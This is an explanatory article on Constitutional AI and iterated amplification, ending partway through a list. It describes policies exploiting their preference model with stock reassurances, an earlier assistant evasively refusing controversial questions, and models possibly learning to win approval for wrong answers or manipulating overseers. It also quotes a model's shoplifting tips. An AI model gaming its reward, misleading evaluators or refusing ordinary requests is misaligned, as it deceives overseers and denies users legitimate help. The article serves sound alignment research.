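# Constitutional AI and AI feedback as a partial form of iterated amplification

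## Why AI models are used to judge other AI models

Constitutional AI is a method for training AI assistants in which a language model, applying principles that people wrote, makes judgments that human raters would otherwise make. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2022. Iterated amplification, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, is a method for training an AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. An AI learns from feedback on how well it is doing, and both methods address the problem that people cannot always provide enough feedback, or feedback that is good enough.

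### From text predictor to assistant

A large language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to help anyone. If a user types "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a scuffed wall. What can I do?", a pretrained model may well continue with a second tenant's complaint, because on web forums one complaint tends to follow another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, treated this as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting a web page is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely. To address it, they applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT.

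In a preliminary stage, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This produced a first version of the policy, the usual term for the model being trained, which generates the responses. RLHF proper then takes three steps.

The first step is to collect comparisons. Suppose the model answers a tenant's question about a landlord's deductions twice. Response A tells the tenant to ask for an itemised list of deductions, compare it with move-in photographs, and send a dated letter about normal wear and tear. Response B remarks that landlords often do this and suggests a lawyer. A rater picks A. The rater does not have to write the ideal answer, which matters because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. For InstructGPT,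 about 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time, so roughly a quarter of the verdicts might have gone the other way with a different rater.

Next, a second model learns from these comparisons to give any response a single number. This is the preference model (Ouyang and colleagues call it a reward model). Only differences between its scores carry meaning, and they translate into probabilities:

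P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 1.4 and answer B scores 0.3, the difference of 1.1 corresponds to odds of three to one that a rater prefers A. Adding ten points to every score would not change these odds. Training adjusts the scores so that the preference model assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The trained model can then score answers that no rater has seen, on any topic.

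The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a new answer to the landlord question, and the preference model's score for that answer is the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats this over many thousands of prompts. Without a constraint, the policy would start to exploit flaws in the preference model, which only approximates the raters. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The penalty is a fixed weight times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become. With an illustrative weight of 0.1, an answer that has become 150 times more likely loses half a point, nearly half of the margin by which A beat B.

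The procedure worked well enough that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to "human values" in general.

In the third step of RLHF, the reward comes from the preference model, and people contribute only through the comparisons that trained it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF already used an AI model as a judge, and they proposed having a model supply the comparisons as well.

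### The price and opacity of human labels

AI models are used as judges partly because they cost less than people. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Bai and colleagues used a model to generate 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. At 2026 prices, that many would cost roughly $180,000 or more from people and less than $2,000 from a model. Labels also lose value as the model in training changes, because comparisons work best when the responses come from that model or a close relative, so buying them once is not enough. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as small.

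The other complaint, made by Bai and colleagues, is that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect, even when a developer publishes them. Anthropic's earlier assistant, for example, often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation. No one had set evasiveness as a goal, but Bai and colleagues traced it to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts in thousands of separate choices. Anthropic later told its workers to favour replies that engage and explain, but the old comparisons still rewarded evasion, and changing the objective would have meant collecting new ones.

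Bai and colleagues coined the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for training with an AI model's preferences instead of a person's. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as RLHF with one substitution: the probability that an AI model prefers one response to another replaces the probability that a person does. The preference model and the reinforcement learning can stay the same.

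Constitutional AI is a kind of RLAIF that adds a stage before reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses using a set of written principles, called the constitution, and the policy is trained on the rewritten versions. A feedback model then compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a given principle. In the 2022 experiments, these choices replaced human comparisons only for harmlessness; the preference model was still trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

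RLAIF does not require a constitution. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM 2 which of two responses was better. Some prompts included little more than that question, while others added detailed guidance like that given to human annotators. Such guidance is also a set of written criteria, so the distinction is a little blurred, but developers intend a constitution to provide the human contribution through a short list of principles. Human raters compared summaries from the resulting policies with those from a baseline trained only on examples. They preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries 71 percent of the time and the RLHF policy's 73 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On dialogue meant to draw out harmful replies, raters judged 88 percent of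 the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

That is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for summaries and everyday conversation. But because people did the final scoring, this kind of experiment can show that a model judges about as usefully as people do on tasks they can judge, but not that it judges well where people judge badly. Bai and colleagues also used crowdworkers' preferences as their main measure, so their results have the same limit.

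Even within these limits, replacing human feedback with AI feedback has a drawback. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the noise but not the bias, and the policy learns that bias. Lambert adds that companies still use human data and regard it as a competitive advantage.

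### Tasks that people judge badly

The rule of thumb assumes that human judgments, taken together, centre on the right answer, but for some tasks they do not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's work under time limits. Readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Before the model had any RLHF training, the readers were wrong on 41 to 43 percent of the questions, where random guessing would give 50 percent, and the students were wrong on 31 percent of the programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with an average of 34 in the benchmark's own test suites.

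Wen and colleagues' stronger claim, that RLHF made the models better at winning approval for wrong answers, is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the training setup. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no support for the claim. The error rates from before training are unaffected because they do not depend on that setup.

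Much of the trouble in these cases comes from limited time, and readers who took longer supplied the correct answers. Other tasks stay hard however long anyone looks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the paper that set out iterated amplification, gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work that can be "beyond human scale". One person can neither do such a job nor take in enough of the situation to judge an AI that does it. Waiting to see how the economy turns out would eventually show how well the AI did, but far too slowly for training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a related class called hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment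 goes wrong systematically. One example is deciding what a set of laboratory results implies about the safety of a more advanced model. On such tasks human approval does not indicate correctness, even with more raters, and training for approval makes things worse because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Scalable oversight is research on supervision that stays reliable as models become more capable than their supervisors. The term's meaning has shifted, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016 the problem was how to make good use of limited human oversight. By 2022 it was how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Cheap AI labels help a lot with the first problem, but a model that only reproduces human judgment would be no better than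 people at supervising such systems.

The 2022 definition comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which also reports a small test of whether a model can help a person judge. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The sample was tiny. Each of the two tasks had 100 questions and four participants, not counting one who was excluded for doing better than the model without assistance. Still, the result gives some reason to think that a person and a fallible model can together reach answers that neither would reach alone.

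Iterated amplification is a proposed training method in which a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the current model. The person splits the question into smaller ones, gives those to the copies, and combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved model. Christiano and colleagues held that the person is necessary because nothing else in the process defines a good answer.

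### The 2018 proposal and the 2022 method

Bai and colleagues placed Constitutional AI in this line of work. They used "scaling supervision" to mean techniques in which AI helps people supervise AI, using less but higher-quality human input. They cited the 2018 amplification paper as one of two specific proposals for doing this; the other was debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. They hoped such methods would work for very capable systems, on the condition that the supervising model grows in ability along with the model it supervises and remains aligned with what people intend.

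The two papers also have personal links, though these do not show that one method grew out of the other. The 2022 paper's acknowledgments thank Paul Christiano, first author of the amplification paper, for discussions, and Dario Amodei is an author of both papers. The 2022 paper's contribution statement credits the main ideas to Jared Kaplan, who developed them in conversation with three colleagues at Anthropic. Amodei helped lead development of the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and the statement also lists him among the many colleagues whose conversations helped shape the ideas.

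Later researchers have not settled how to classify Constitutional AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists both it and amplification under scalable oversight but describes them differently: in Constitutional AI, written principles partly substitute for continuous human judgment, whereas amplification breaks a hard evaluation into pieces that people can supervise. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using in production the kind of scalable oversight protocols that researchers have tested in limited settings. Anthropic does, however, use Constitutional AI for its Claude models, as Lambert reports. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays "a crucial role" in training, and Anthropic gives alignment with its values as a goal in training Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September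 2026. If Constitutional AI is a form of amplification, part of a proposal for supervising systems beyond human ability is already in commercial use, but if it is only a cheaper way to get the judgments people would have made anyway, the harder problem of supervising such systems remains unsolved.

The first question is whether Constitutional AI does what amplification requires. In amplification, a person splits up a question and assembles the answer, whereas the people who write the principles for Constitutional AI do so beforehand and are absent when the feedback model compares two responses. The second question is what the human contribution rests on. RLHF uses the preferences of particular raters, and a critic can ask who they were and what instructions they had. The harmlessness training of the 2022 models relied on two sets of sixteen principles, one for criticising and rewriting responses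 and one for comparing them, and on a model's reading of both. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research. The answer to the second question depends on how much the wording of the principles determines and whose judgment decides the rest.

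## What iterated amplification is and what it requires

Whether Constitutional AI is a form of iterated amplification depends on which parts of amplification are essential. Christiano and colleagues described a general method, then made several specific choices to test it on a small scale. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of their paper, describes experiments on "simple toy algorithmic domains" and presents the idea as preliminary.

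### A person working with copies of the model

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model in training X. Amplify^H(X) is the system made up of H and several copies of X, and X learns from this system as it would otherwise learn from H alone.

In the 2018 version, H poses subquestions one at a time and writes a final answer after a fixed number of them. Amplification here means using more time and computation to get a better answer than one copy of X would give. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses "distillation" for the step in which X learns to give that answer directly. The subquestions serve only to produce training data, and X may learn to reach the same answer in a quite different way.

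X needs far more training answers than a person could supply, so Christiano and colleagues added a second model, H', that predicts H's decisions. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The program draws a question, H answers it with help from X, and the program stores a transcript of every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
2. H' learns from these transcripts to predict which subquestion H will ask next and what final answer H will give.
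3. The program draws many more questions, and H' answers them in H's place, again with help from X.
4. X learns, by supervised learning on the question-and-answer pairs from the third process, to give those answers directly.

H' needs much less data than it would take to learn the whole task, because it learns only how to choose subquestions and combine the replies. But its training must continue as X improves, because H chooses each subquestion based on X's earlier replies. When those replies change, they lead to situations that the old transcripts do not cover.

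At the start, X answers at random and is no use to H. H can still answer the easiest questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too. The answers X is trained to copy therefore change throughout training. To make them change less abruptly, Christiano and colleagues used an average of X's recent versions, instead of the latest one, for the copies that help H.

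### One question from start to finish

One of the test tasks used permutations, which are rules for rearranging a set of items. Take a rule σ that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 3. The question is where item 1 ends up after five applications, written σ^5(1). H can look up a single application at any time and always gets the correct result. For odd powers, H also has this identity:

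σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

For five applications, k is 2. H asks a copy of X for σ^2(1) and gets 7. H then asks for σ^2(7) and gets 6. Finally, H looks up σ(6), which is 3, and gives that as the answer. The question and answer join X's training data. This training example includes the whole permutation but none of the steps in between, so X has to produce 3 directly.

H can compute second and third powers without X. Each round of training then roughly doubles the range, to powers of up to 7, 15, 31 and finally 63, the highest in the test. For example, once X can compute fifth powers directly, H can compute σ^10 by asking X for σ^5 twice. H's own knowledge doesn't grow over these rounds. Without X, H would have to delegate to other copies of H, which would delegate to further copies in turn. Christiano and colleagues describe a successfully trained X as approximating "an exponentially large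 team" of these copies.

H can also use the copies to compare candidate answers. In another task, finding the shortest route between two points in a network, H asks X for the first step and then gets an alternative, either a second reply from X or a random neighbouring point. If both are possible first steps, H asks how far each one is from the destination and returns the nearer one.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

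The other three of the five tasks were tracing a variable through a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over every input that fits a pattern, and finding the label that belongs to a group of connected points. Problems grew from size 8 to size 64, getting harder whenever X reached 85 percent accuracy on its training pairs. Christiano and colleagues compared the results with those of a model trained on the correct answers.

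Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. However, it used about twice as much computation per question. Generating one answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to X and H', and X trains on each answer about ten times, so generating the data takes roughly as much computation as learning from it.

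These experiments did not test the human part of the proposal, because H was a hand-coded algorithm that could split every question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. The tasks also had known right answers, which made scoring easy, but the method is meant for tasks that lack them. The experiments do show that X can learn from a target that changes during training, without being given the right answers, and that training remains stable. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions later work that studied this family of schemes with human overseers or stand-ins for them.

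### Why the method needs a person

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned in a similar loop. A slow search used a neural network many times to find better moves than the network's first guess, and the network then learned to predict the moves that the search chose. The rules of Go determine who has won, which gave the search an external objective. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference is that their method has no such objective. The way the human coordinates the copies therefore has to define what counts as a good answer.

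Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. As with economic policy, people may judge the designs badly, and the results take ten years to arrive, which is too slow for training. H therefore asks copies of X to compare how useful the designs are, compare their costs and look for risks. Each question splits further, with cost, for instance, dividing into construction, maintenance and the disruption caused by building work. But at some point H has to decide how much a longer wait for one group of riders counts against a lower bill for the whole city. No measurement can settle this, so the weighting exists only in how H combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn it there, along with how to forecast and estimate costs. If an external measure of quality existed, an AI could search for whatever predictor scored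 best, and no human would need to propose a decomposition.

By the same reasoning, someone had to supply the goal in the experiments too, and the researchers did so by writing the rule for splitting each question. People can therefore provide direction by writing instructions before training begins, at least when those instructions cover every case. They do for permutations, but nobody has a comparable rule for transit systems.

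### Imitation and reward

Christiano and colleagues present question-answering, delegation through subquestions and supervised learning as design decisions. In a later version, the amplified system, Amplify^H(X), could define a reward for the model X to maximise by reinforcement learning, and they suspect that many important applications would work this way. Constitutional AI's use of reinforcement learning therefore does not rule it out as a form of iterated amplification.

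Hubinger (2020) explained in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the choice affects safety. In what Hubinger calls imitative amplification, X learns to reproduce the composite system's answers. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, this process would end in a vast tree of people consulting one another, known as HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). All the thinking in HCH is human, but its safety still depends on the people in it and how they work.

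In approval-based amplification, X instead learns to produce whatever the composite system approves of. The ideal end point is a tree in which people alternate with models that have learned to win approval. This could make the system more capable, because a person may recognise a good idea that no person would have thought of. It could also fill the system with convincing but wrong ideas, because the training directly rewards X for fooling H. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee good behaviour from such a tree. One remedy is to score each answer by its distance from what the person would have done before seeing it. That can restore HCH as the end point, but the system would presumably lose the ideas that no person would have thought of.

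### Five conditions

Apart from the design decisions of 2018, a training method must meet five conditions to count as amplification and to work as Christiano and colleagues hoped. This list is a reconstruction from their paper and Christiano's other writing, not one they drew up themselves.

1. Composite: the training signal comes from a system that contains copies of the learner.
2. Advantage: that system does better than the learner does alone.
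3. Human direction: a person, or a model fitted to that person's decisions, determines how the system uses the copies.
4. Repetition: the step recurs as the learner improves, so that better copies produce better training data.
5. Preservation: each round leaves the learner aligned enough with what people intend to help in the next.

The composite, advantage, human direction and repetition conditions all come from the 2018 paper. The composite condition is the definition of Amplify^H(X). It excludes standard RLHF, in which people compare responses without the model's help. It also excludes training a model to copy a separate, stronger model.

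Christiano and colleagues call advantage their key assumption, but a small advantage is enough. If ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one, X has something to learn from. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) accordingly defines amplification as using one policy to construct another that is strictly better, however much slower. A policy that answers in a second might take a day in its amplified form. In one example, a system replies "I don't know" when asked whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, although it can correctly say how much of each a litre of water dissolves (360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar). A person who asks for the two figures separately can report that sugar is about six times more soluble, which the system could not have reported by itself.

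The same post describes a case where the assumption may fail. Suppose workers must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each has only one day and has never encountered calculus. No worker could learn the theory in that time, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who each lack it. Christiano thought this looked hard. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes the method as relying on people's ability to decompose complex tasks safely. Newer proposals still make this assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help reduce any question that is too hard for people to supervise to questions they can supervise. The paper presents people's ability to supervise the resulting questions as a hypothesis.

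A person can direct the process without taking part in every answer. H' already generates the training data in H's place, and Christiano and colleagues expected that a very sophisticated X might eventually choose subquestions too. Hubinger adds that X could take H's place for a fixed share of the time, or more often when it is confident, with effectively the same result. In these arrangements the stand-in depends on a person's decisions, either because it learned from them or because the person still makes some of them.

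That tie may break. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes a related scheme in which a person's approval governs an AI's plans. A person could not inspect the billions or trillions of plans involved, so a learned substitute would have to judge them, and the paper asks what happens when the substitute's judgments diverge from the person's. It also expresses doubt that any of the amplification algorithms would work very well. The 2018 design has a partial safeguard, because H continues to answer some questions and H' continues to learn from them. But this corrects H' only on the kinds of questions that H still sees. In the experiments, H' was also predicting a simple algorithm, which is much easier to match than a person.

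Iterated amplification must be repeated, which distinguishes it from a single round of improvement. In *Capability amplification*, the process starts from a policy that does nothing, so the first amplified system is just a person working without help.

### Whether alignment survives each round

Preservation has the least support in the 2018 paper, where the hope is that X will learn the goal as it becomes competent. Christiano argued for it elsewhere by induction, starting with a person whose intentions are acceptable. If a model learns from an acceptable overseer, and the training is robust enough to hold in unfamiliar situations, the model will be acceptable too. If a person then works with copies of an acceptable model, and their collaboration introduces no new aims, the combined system will also be acceptable. That system becomes the next overseer, and the argument repeats. Both steps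 look plausible, but Christiano had not formalised either and was unsure whether anyone fully could.

But a model might be acceptable only with high probability, and the chance of failure could then grow with every round. *AI Alignment* lists the assumption that errors do not keep accumulating as crucial to the method. In the permutation task, suppose X is right 99 percent of the time on second and third powers. A fifth power needs two correct replies, so H gets it right about 98 percent of the time. If mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy on the highest powers, four doublings up, is about 85 percent. Christiano and colleagues found that the composite system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below. In their experiments, X could keep improving at the lower levels because H's lookups were always correct. But no lookup can correct a small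 distortion in how X weighs riders' waiting times against cost, and H may not notice it among many replies. Copies of one model also tend to share their mistakes, so asking several of them the same question offers less protection than asking several people.

Christiano argued that small errors need not be fatal if a system is sufficiently corrigible, meaning that it helps people to correct it. Such a system would tend to become more corrigible, because it would help its overseers find and repair its remaining flaws. On this view, training only has to produce a system within a broad "basin of attraction", from which it would improve. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this. It argues that, on the original notion of corrigibility, nothing draws an imperfect system towards greater corrigibility; engineers merely keep the chance to improve its other properties.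 This objection challenges the assumption that errors would shrink by themselves, but it does not refute Christiano's argument outright, because his notion of corrigibility was somewhat different.

The reward-based version has another weakness when X, the model being trained, also helps H define the reward. X could influence H's judgment so that H rewards that influence, and training would then reinforce the manipulation. Christiano suggested that H could prevent this by sometimes judging without X's help, or by consulting an older version of X that is not being trained.

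## How Constitutional AI turns written principles into training data

In iterated amplification, the model answers at random at first, so the person does all the work in the first round. Bai and colleagues started Constitutional AI much further along, with a model already trained with RLHF to follow instructions well. They used that skill to produce rewritten answers and comparisons between answers as training data for harmlessness. A harmless answer, in their sense, neither hurts the user nor helps the user do harm. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters.

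### Rewriting answers to harmful requests

The starting model had learned only from comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply, so it would help with almost anything. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model recommends going when the store is busy, taking small things such as candy and gum, and avoiding anything with a security tag.

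The program then adds two instructions to the conversation, one requesting a critique of the answer and one requesting a revision. Each such pair counts as one principle, and Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen. In a typical pair, the model has to identify anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in its last response, and then rewrite the response without it. The program draws a pair at random, and repeats the step until the model has revised its answer four times. On the theft question, this happened:

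1. In its first critique, the model objects that the answer gives practical advice on committing a crime. Its revision advises strongly against theft and suggests assistance programmes or food banks.
2. In the second, it calls the new answer perfect and barely changes it.
3. In the third, it complains that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already did. The revision condemns theft more strongly and ends with a plea not to commit a crime.
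4. In the fourth, it worries that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. The revision leaves out the law and adds a line about treating others ethically and respectfully.

One of the sixteen pairs is about whether an answer suits young children, and the program evidently drew it for the fourth step. Nothing in the question suggests that a child wrote it, and the last version no longer says that shoplifting is a crime. The first revision made nearly all the useful changes. Bai and colleagues likewise found that the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. They also found that the critiques were often inaccurate and that large models revised about as well without writing one.

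Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell, as one would expect when a model stops doing what the user asked. They caution that these scores are less reliable at higher values. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, though they thought it made the revisions more varied.

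Bai and colleagues ran this process on 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them while red-teaming, or trying to bait a model into producing something harmful, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 from examples. Revising each prompt's answer four times produced about 730,000 rewritten answers. The researchers then finetuned (further trained) a pretrained model on all of these, not only the final versions. To keep the new model helpful, they also trained it on two of the starting model's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

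The critiques do not appear in this training data. The new model is trained on each question followed directly by a rewritten answer, so it has to learn to give such an answer at once, much as X in the permutation task learned to give the result without the intermediate steps.

This stage mainly prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes writes. A model that readily gives advice on shoplifting will rarely refuse and explain why. Finetuning makes such explanations common from the start, so reinforcement learning takes less time to find them.

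### Comparing answers

In the second stage, the finetuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then receives the conversation, both answers (labelled A and B) and one principle, drawn at random from a second set of sixteen. Under one of these principles, the model should choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's input ends where the letter of the better answer should come next.

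In the basic version, the feedback model is a pretrained model with no training as an assistant. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so Bai and colleagues could use the probabilities of the two answer letters instead of having the model write an opinion. Suppose that answer A to the theft question mentions food banks and answer B only scolds. The feedback model might give the letter A a probability of 0.30 and the letter B 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other continuations. Dividing each letter's probability by the sum of the two gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The pair then enters the training data with 0.75 as the target for A, which is called a soft label because it records the strength of the preference, while a hard label would record only that A was preferred.

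The feedback model made one comparison for each of the 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues trained a single preference model on these comparisons and the human comparisons for helpfulness. The feedback model produced about 57 percent of the combined comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then ran as it does in RLHF, starting from the finetuned model. That model had also written the answers in the comparisons, so the preference model was scoring answers similar to those it had been trained on, at least early on. The policy was trained on about 1.28 million prompts, roughly one in seven of them written by people.

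### Soft and clamped labels

Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. If calibration were perfect, answers that the model gave a 75 percent chance of being the better one would be better three times in four.

The preference model learns to turn each target into a gap between two scores. Under the usual training loss, the ideal gap for a target t is

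gap = ln(t / (1 − t))

A target of 0.75 requires a score gap of 1.1, the same as the gap between the two landlord answers, and a target of 0.99 requires 4.6. No gap is large enough to reach a hard label of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Bai and colleagues found that their labels were no longer well calibrated when they tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. They used the helpful-only model as the judge because it wrote better reasoning than the pretrained model. Its reasoning typically ended by naming the answer it judged better. Once a text contains the words "option (B) is the best response", the letter B is an almost certain continuation, however close the two answers were. Nearly every label was therefore close to 0 or 1.

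As a remedy, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities, changing any above 60 percent to 60 and any below 40 to 40. This was simpler than the alternative of sampling several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaging the results. A looser range of 20 to 80 percent had helped slightly, and 40 to 60 helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The formula may explain why such a drastic cut can help. A target of 0.6 requires a gap of only 0.4. If training includes a penalty for drift like InstructGPT's, with the same illustrative weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.4 justifies multiplying the odds of the better answer over the worse one by nearly 60. A gap of 4.6 justifies multiplying them by about 10^20, at which point the penalty hardly restrains the policy.

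Human comparisons already have some of this softness because people disagree. If one rater in four would have picked the other answer, hard labels on many similar pairs average about 0.75. A model that reasons its way to the same verdict every time provides no such disagreement, so clamping its probabilities adds some uncertainty artificially. But clamping also erases differences in the strength of preferences. A refusal is preferred to instructions for poisoning someone by 60 to 40, and a polite reply is preferred to a slightly rude one by the same margin.

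### What the 2022 experiments found

Before training on AI judgments, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could judge replies. They used 438 pairs of replies that Anthropic's researchers had written or ranked. Of these, 221 came from earlier work, and the best models already got well over 90 percent of them right. The other 217 were new and harder, and most concerned subtle kinds of harm. Bai and colleagues compared the language models with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Larger language models judged better, and writing out their reasoning helped the larger ones considerably. Averaging five chains of reasoning helped a little more. At 52 billion parameters, the language models were approaching the accuracy of the preference models, and the trend suggested that larger language models would match it.

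The main results come from live conversations. A crowdworker wrote the human side, two models replied at each turn, and the worker picked one of the replies. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 of these choices for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots (versions saved during training) of models of different kinds and sizes. They converted the choices into Elo scores. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means that workers prefer that model about 64 percent of the time. If they spread the tests evenly, each snapshot took part in only about 680 harmlessness choices, and choices within one conversation are related, so small differences in score mean little.

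Workers compared the constitutional models with the helpful-only model and with an RLHF baseline trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the first stage alone, which used critique and revision, the finetuned model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the baseline, and less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning, workers found the constitutional policies significantly more harmless than the baseline, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Training on labels produced with step-by-step reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

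The replies to the theft question show what workers were choosing between. The RLHF baseline apologises and declines to respond. The constitutional policy replies that stealing is never okay and can harm employees and other customers. It suggests using assistance programmes, finding a job or asking loved ones for help, and ends by offering support.

That closing offer is a mild case of a wider problem. When reinforcement learning went on too long, the policies began to exploit the preference model. Their replies to harmful prompts became too harsh or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy". The main policy has similar problems. At least four of its published replies, including the one about theft, include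 "I'm here to support you". When a user asked only whether Asians can be trusted, it gave advice on becoming an equal opportunity employer and suggested therapy.

Bai and colleagues responded by rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers. They also found that using all sixteen principles, instead of one for every comparison, made the preference model more robust. They describe most of these improvements as qualitative, so the evidence is largely their own reading of the outputs.

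### A baseline that had learned to evade

The comparison with RLHF has a flaw that favours Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues told the workers in the final tests to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. But the RLHF baseline had learned from the older comparisons, which rewarded evasion, so it was marked down for behaviour that its training had encouraged. The workers also differed, since most of the older comparisons came from Upwork and MTurk workers, while Surge AI provided the workers for the final tests.

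Bai and colleagues disclose all this, and their results show signs of it. The baseline's harmlessness Elo fell late in training, even though its training rewarded harmlessness. They suspected that it was becoming more evasive. They also trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, the baseline became steadily less harmful during training, as the constitutional policies did. The ratings used to train this model may be inconsistent, because workers may use the scale differently, but evasion still explains the falling Elo better than harm does.

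The 438-pair test may have the same bias. Some of the newer pairs count an evasive reply as the worse one, but the human-trained preference models had probably learned to reward evasion. If so, the test would make AI judges look closer to the human-trained models than they were.

The constitutional policies also began reinforcement learning from a model already finetuned on harmless answers, whereas the baseline began from a pretrained model. A clean test of AI labels against human ones would have required new human comparisons, made under the new instruction, and the same starting point for both policies. Later studies, such as one by Lee and colleagues, compared the two kinds of label more directly. Still, the 2022 experiment shows that the whole pipeline produced an assistant that workers preferred by the new standard.

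### What people still supplied

In their abstract, Bai and colleagues describe a list of principles as the only human oversight. That is roughly right for the harmlessness labels, but people contributed to the results in at least six ways:

- Crowdworkers wrote 135,296 ordinary prompts and chose the more helpful reply to each. Comparisons of this kind shaped the helpful-only model, which wrote all the critiques and revisions, and they also make up the human part of the preference model's data.
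- Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 red-team prompts. They did not have to label any replies for the constitutional policies, but their choice of what to ask indicated where harm was likely. The generated prompts extended their choices.
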